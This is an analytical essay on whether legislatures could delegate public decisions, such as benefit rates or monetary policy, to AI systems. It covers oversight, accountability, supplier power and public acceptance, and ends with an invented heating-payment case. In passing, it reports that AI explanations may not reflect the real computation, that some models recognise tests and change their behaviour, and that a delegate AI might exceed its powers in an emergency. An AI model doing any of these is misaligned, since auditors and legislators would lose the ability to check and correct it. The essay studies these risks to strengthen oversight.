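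Rost thinks the other two problems need new political theory. One is how to justify a decision to people who could never follow the reasons for it. The other is what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination, which means living under someone who could interfere with you at will, even if they never do. Citizens normally protect themselves by contesting decisions, but it isn't clear how they would do that against an AI that could outthink them all.

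Rost shows that secrecy is a lesser problem than incomprehensibility, using the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult it when sentencing, with warnings about its limitations. The company that made COMPAS treated its workings as a trade secret, but the underlying model was simple enough for people to understand. If researchers learn to translate an AI system's reasoning into terms people can follow, Rost's problem of justification becomes a technical one.

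### Does this apply to present systems?

Rost's account somewhat overstates how well the checks on central bankers work. Hearings seldom probe the choice of interest rate, and sanctions are rare even after large mistakes. The US Senate gave Jerome Powell a second term in May 2022, when inflation was above 8 percent. The checks aren't fully separate from one another for human delegates either, because a legislator who can't follow monetary policy will struggle both to question a governor and to decide whether to reappoint one.

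A central bank and an AI delegate differ partly in degree. Rost agrees that there is no sharp threshold, and thinks the checks could weaken together wherever an AI system's abilities grow faster than people's means of understanding it. How well the checks work depends as much on the task as on the system. A proof can be very hard to find but easy for a computer to check, so mathematicians can safely use one from a machine that is better at mathematics than they are. People can't check a benefit rate that way because they can't see what would have happened at a different rate, though a randomised trial can give a good estimate.

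*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) offers a more practical way to sort tasks. It considers whether there is enough data to learn from, whether the rules stay fixed, whether the objective is clear, whether one official could make the decision, whether anyone can be held responsible, and how bad a mistake would be. Routine forecasting does well on these questions. A global financial crisis does badly on all of them, partly because a typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43.

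Setting interest rates seems to fall in between. There is plenty of data and the target is clear, but people change their behaviour once they learn how the central bank responds. Danielsson and Uthemann think an AI system could learn about these reactions from past policy changes, but not from policies that nobody has tried. A system that adjusted policy to raise life satisfaction would have the same problem, along with a much less reliable measure of its target. Legislators might therefore be unable to judge such a system even if it were no cleverer than they were.

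### Could overseers use AI too?

Overseers could try to close the gap with AI systems of their own. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes that the agencies that support the US Congress run an AI assistant that can read the full record behind a regulation. It cites a recent change to one number in a US air-quality standard, which took three years and drew 700,000 comments. A legislator could ask the assistant which assumptions most affected the result. The assistant might report that the benefits exceed the costs only at a certain value for a human life, and show how the result changes at a lower value.

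This would help legislators who have few staff, but they would have to trust the assistant. Danielsson and Uthemann expect governments and private firms to buy AI from the same handful of companies. An assistant built on the same model as the delegate would probably overlook many of the same mistakes. Danielsson and Uthemann advise authorities to use different AI systems from those used by the firms they supervise, and to consult several suppliers on important questions.

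If two systems disagree, legislators may not know which to believe, but they know what to investigate. They can also test an assistant on past decisions whose faults are already known. Neither step helps if they don't want to investigate. Caputo admits that AI can't make Congress supervise agencies it would rather blame, and members of Congress have tended to take an interest in the Federal Reserve mainly when the economy is doing badly.

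### Reasons that may not be the real ones

American law requires an agency to defend a decision with the reasons it had at the time, not ones it thought of later. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) proposes the same rule for AI systems. An AI system's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Human officials also disguise their reasons, but colleagues who heard the discussion can contradict them, and an official's years of speeches and votes make some excuses hard to believe.

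An AI system's written explanation may have little to do with the computation that produced its decision. In his later article, Caputo warns that courts relying on such explanations would learn only that an agency could give a plausible account of what its system did.

Auditors can rerun a program on the same data with one detail changed, such as the date of the next election, and see whether its decision changes, which they could never do with Burns. This test works only if the program behaves the same way during testing as in use, but researchers have found that some models recognise tests and change their behaviour.

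### Nobody to dismiss and nobody to dissent

A human supervisor who makes a serious mistake may be retrained, dismissed or even prosecuted. Danielsson and Uthemann ask who should answer for the same mistake if an AI system makes it. A legislature can replace the system, but the threat of replacement doesn't make the system more careful the way it might a central bank governor.

An AI system can be easier to correct than a group of officials, though. Caputo points out that when thousands of officials decide benefit claims and one is biased, overturning a single decision does little to change the rest. A correction to a shared program applies to every later case. So replacing people with AI may make mistakes easier to fix but leave nobody to blame for them. Caputo proposes that agencies name the officials who own each system and can authorise changes to it. Those officials could at least explain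 why they chose the system and kept using it, even if they couldn't explain a particular decision.

An authority that uses one AI system for every decision also repeats that system's mistakes everywhere, whereas a mistake by one of many supervisors may not be shared by the others. Suppose nine committee members vote on a question and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 73 percent of the time. Nine copies of a model that is right 60 percent of the time do no better than one copy if they always agree.

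Real committees gain less than this, because their members read the same forecasts and often make the same mistake, as they did in 2021. But a member who disagrees also gives legislators an alternative to ask about. Copies of one model can take on different roles and argue, as in the simulated Fed meetings, but they still share its errors. Models from different companies would vary more, at least if the companies had trained them on different data.

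### The supplier and the off switch

Few governments could build a leading AI system themselves. Danielsson and Uthemann note that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and that the median salary for data and AI specialists at American banks was $901,000 in 2022. They add that adapting an existing system is much cheaper, so most authorities would probably adapt or buy one.

The AI's supplier would then have an influence over it that no company has over a central bank's committee. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that language models carry values from their training and from corporate decisions, and that users may absorb these values without noticing. An update meant to improve the product for other customers could also change how the system treats people on benefits. A law that barred ministers from instructing the system wouldn't stop them from pressuring its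 supplier, which might want other government contracts.

Caputo suggests rights to audit the system, the ability to switch suppliers, government experts who can evaluate the system, and public development of the most important systems. These would reduce the supplier's power, but a government would have to secure them before it came to depend on the system.

Danielsson and Uthemann think officials could become dependent on AI even if they use it only for advice. As the advice proves reliable, officials trust it more and lose other ways of making the decision. The system may also present one option as sensible and the alternatives as disastrous, leaving them little real choice. Eventually they may not dare to turn it off, because it performs functions that nobody else can. A stock exchange can suspend trading in a crash, but Danielsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability* that shutting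 down AI systems that many institutions relied on might do more damage than leaving them on.

These are predictions, not findings from a government that tried to withdraw and failed. But they resemble Downey's worry about legislatures that stop making monetary policy. Such dependence on the delegate would weaken any legal power to override it.

Success could also enlarge the delegate's role. Rost expects legislatures to give more tasks to a system that has done well, with a proper vote each time. In an emergency, the system might exceed its powers, and politicians might approve this afterwards because the action worked. He contrasts this with Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC. Cincinnatus resolved the crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. He lived among people who expected him to give up power and could punish him if he didn't.

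### What administrative lawyers would delegate

Administrative law already deals with agencies that know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them. In his 2025 paper, Caputo draws lessons from it for delegating one task to an AI system, deciding how to govern AI itself. A legislature should delegate for a specific purpose and give clear guidance, and it may need to keep some matters for people. The system should give its true reasons and respond to public comments. An accountable person should approve the biggest decisions.

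His 2026 article applies similar ideas to government more broadly. Caputo is most hopeful about cases where officials apply settled criteria to many people, such as deciding whether a claimant meets the legal definition of disability. AI could make these decisions more consistent and explain refusals in plain language. For technical rules, such as air-quality standards, it could organise the evidence but not remove scientific uncertainty. Caputo would not let AI decide conflicts between values, such as how much economic output to give up for lower emissions. Letting it decide them would risk "values laundering", in which a political choice passes for a neutral calculation.

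A wellbeing-optimising AI would be especially prone to this. Its choice between suburban parks and help for people in debt would look like a calculation, but it would depend on how much extra weight the unhappiest people were given.

Caputo also proposes a file for each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. The file would record what the system does, how the agency tested it, how it has changed, and who is responsible for it. An update that significantly changed decisions would require public notice and an explanation. Courts would defer more to agencies whose systems had passed independent audits, though people could still challenge particular flaws.

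The rule on updates would be hard to apply to a system that keeps learning. If only a cut of 5 percent or more in average payments counted as significant, twelve updates that each cut payments by 1 percent would all fall below that threshold, but together they would cut payments by about 11 percent. Agencies could avoid this by comparing every update with the last version that went through the full process. A system can also pass every accuracy test in an audit while pursuing an aim that most voters would reject.

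Governments are adopting AI while lawyers work this out. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) reports that US federal uses of AI doubled between 2023 and 2024, and describes problems with systems in several states, including Arkansas and Michigan. Caputo cites a later federal inventory that listed 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact". *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) observes that the legal standards for delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions still assume human officials.

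In the *Learned Societies* case, an American court ruled against an agency that had used a language model to make decisions. In *A judicial wakeup call on government by AI*, Ascher concludes that a model may be unsuitable for a task if the agency cannot practically check whether its output is accurate. Ascher's concern resembles Rost's but applies to ordinary software that agencies already use.

### Would people accept it?

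Most of the evidence on public opinion comes from Germany. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) cites a survey in which only about 15 percent of people favoured using AI in political decisions. König also found that Germans were sceptical overall when he asked them about AI with different levels of authority in government.

People seem to mind AI less when it helps officials than when it replaces them. Lünich and colleagues asked 1,205 Germans to judge a decision about where to build wind turbines, made either by people alone or by people with AI support. Participants thought the process without AI took citizens' views into account slightly better, but they rated the two processes about equally on fairness and quality of outcome. Describing energy supply as a matter of national security made no detectable difference.

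An earlier German experiment, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews, also tested AI that decided alone. Participants consistently considered that illegitimate.

These studies measure reactions to short descriptions, and people may react differently when they have something to lose from a decision. Lünich and colleagues cite research in which half of Germans accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35 percent accepted one within 500 metres of their home. Public acceptance also isn't enough to make a delegation legitimate, since people can accept a system because they don't know what it does.

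In November 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about handing decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought humanity should in many cases hand decisions to superintelligent AI. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI against losing "agency and control".

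Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also distinguished AI that governs people from AI that does a task, such as driving a car. A follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), reported that he accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning.

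All three companies sell AI and have reason to reassure the public. Their statements are also too general to settle the hard cases. A parliament that voted to let an AI set benefit rates would be using a legitimate democratic process, much as governments did when they made central banks independent. Setting a benefit can also be both a task and an act of government, because it involves both doing the arithmetic and deciding who gets more.

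### An invented case: the weekly heating payment

Suppose a parliament creates a winter heating payment for 2 million poor households, half of them pensioners and half families with children. The payment lasts 20 weeks and must be between £10 and £40 a week. The budget is £1 billion, enough for an average of £25 a week. Parliament fixes the weights and asks an AI system to find the payments that would raise recipients' life satisfaction most.

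One Monday in January, the system calculates that it should give pensioners £36 and families £14. This costs the same as giving everyone £25 and stays within every limit. What happens next depends on the system's role.

| | Adviser to a minister | Formula in law | Proposer to a committee | Independent authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | The minister's | The debate on the formula | Members' statements | The system's, which may not be the real ones |
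| Someone to question and remove | The minister | The legislators who passed it | Committee members | Only the officials who run it |
| Dissent | From other politicians | Before the law passes | At each vote | None, without a second system |
| Taking the power back | The minister can ignore the advice | A new law | A new law | A new law, and staff who can still do the work |
| Protection from pre-election changes | Weak | Strong | Fairly strong | Strong, unless ministers can influence the supplier |

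As an adviser, the system can only recommend the £36 and £14 payments. The minister can reject them and must defend the decision in parliament. But new recommendations arrive every week, and the minister may start approving them without much thought. *The social consequences of AI delegation* warns that human control means little if people merely endorse what a machine suggests.

The minister could also ignore good advice. If an election fell in the tenth week, the minister could pay everyone £40 a week until then, which would use £800 million and leave only £10 a week for the rest of the winter. Publishing the system's advice would make ignoring it more embarrassing, just as Australia's law makes it more embarrassing for a government to overrule its central bank.

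If parliament wants a formula, the system can test thousands of options against past winters during the summer. Parliament might then enact a payment of £15 plus £2 for each degree by which the week's forecast temperature is below 10°C, up to £40. Every household would get £25 at 5°C and £37 at −1°C. Legislators wouldn't need to understand how the system found the formula, because they could judge the formula itself. If they wanted pensioners to get more than families, someone would have to propose that openly.

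The formula would stop the minister from changing the payment to suit election plans, but it couldn't respond to anything parliament had left out, such as a jump in fuel prices. It could also exceed its budget. If the winter were one degree colder than the 5°C average, payments would cost another £80 million, and without that money the funds would run out in the nineteenth week.

A committee of five could handle such surprises by voting each week on the system's proposal and publishing its reasons. Legislators could question the members, and a member who objected to cutting families' payments to £14 could say so. To avoid routine approval, members could write down their own figures before seeing the system's, and auditors could occasionally submit a flawed proposal to test whether anyone noticed. The members would have to vote 20 times in five months, whereas interest-rate committees meet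 about eight times a year. Tucker would also object to letting five unelected people divide money between pensioners and families. Parliament could fix each group's share and let the committee vary only the overall level.

If the system is an independent authority, a million families get £11 a week less from that Monday than they would under an equal payment. The officials who run the system can publish its explanation, but they may not know whether it is true. The minister can't reverse the decision. Parliament's limits still hold, because anyone can check that a £14 payment is between £10 and £40, and separate payment software can refuse anything outside that range. Within those limits, legislators would have to judge the system mainly by its results.

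Parliament could improve that judgement by using the temperature formula in some randomly chosen districts each winter. Comparing those districts with the rest would help show whether the AI's payments did more good. Using the formula would also mean that some officials still knew how to run the scheme without the AI.
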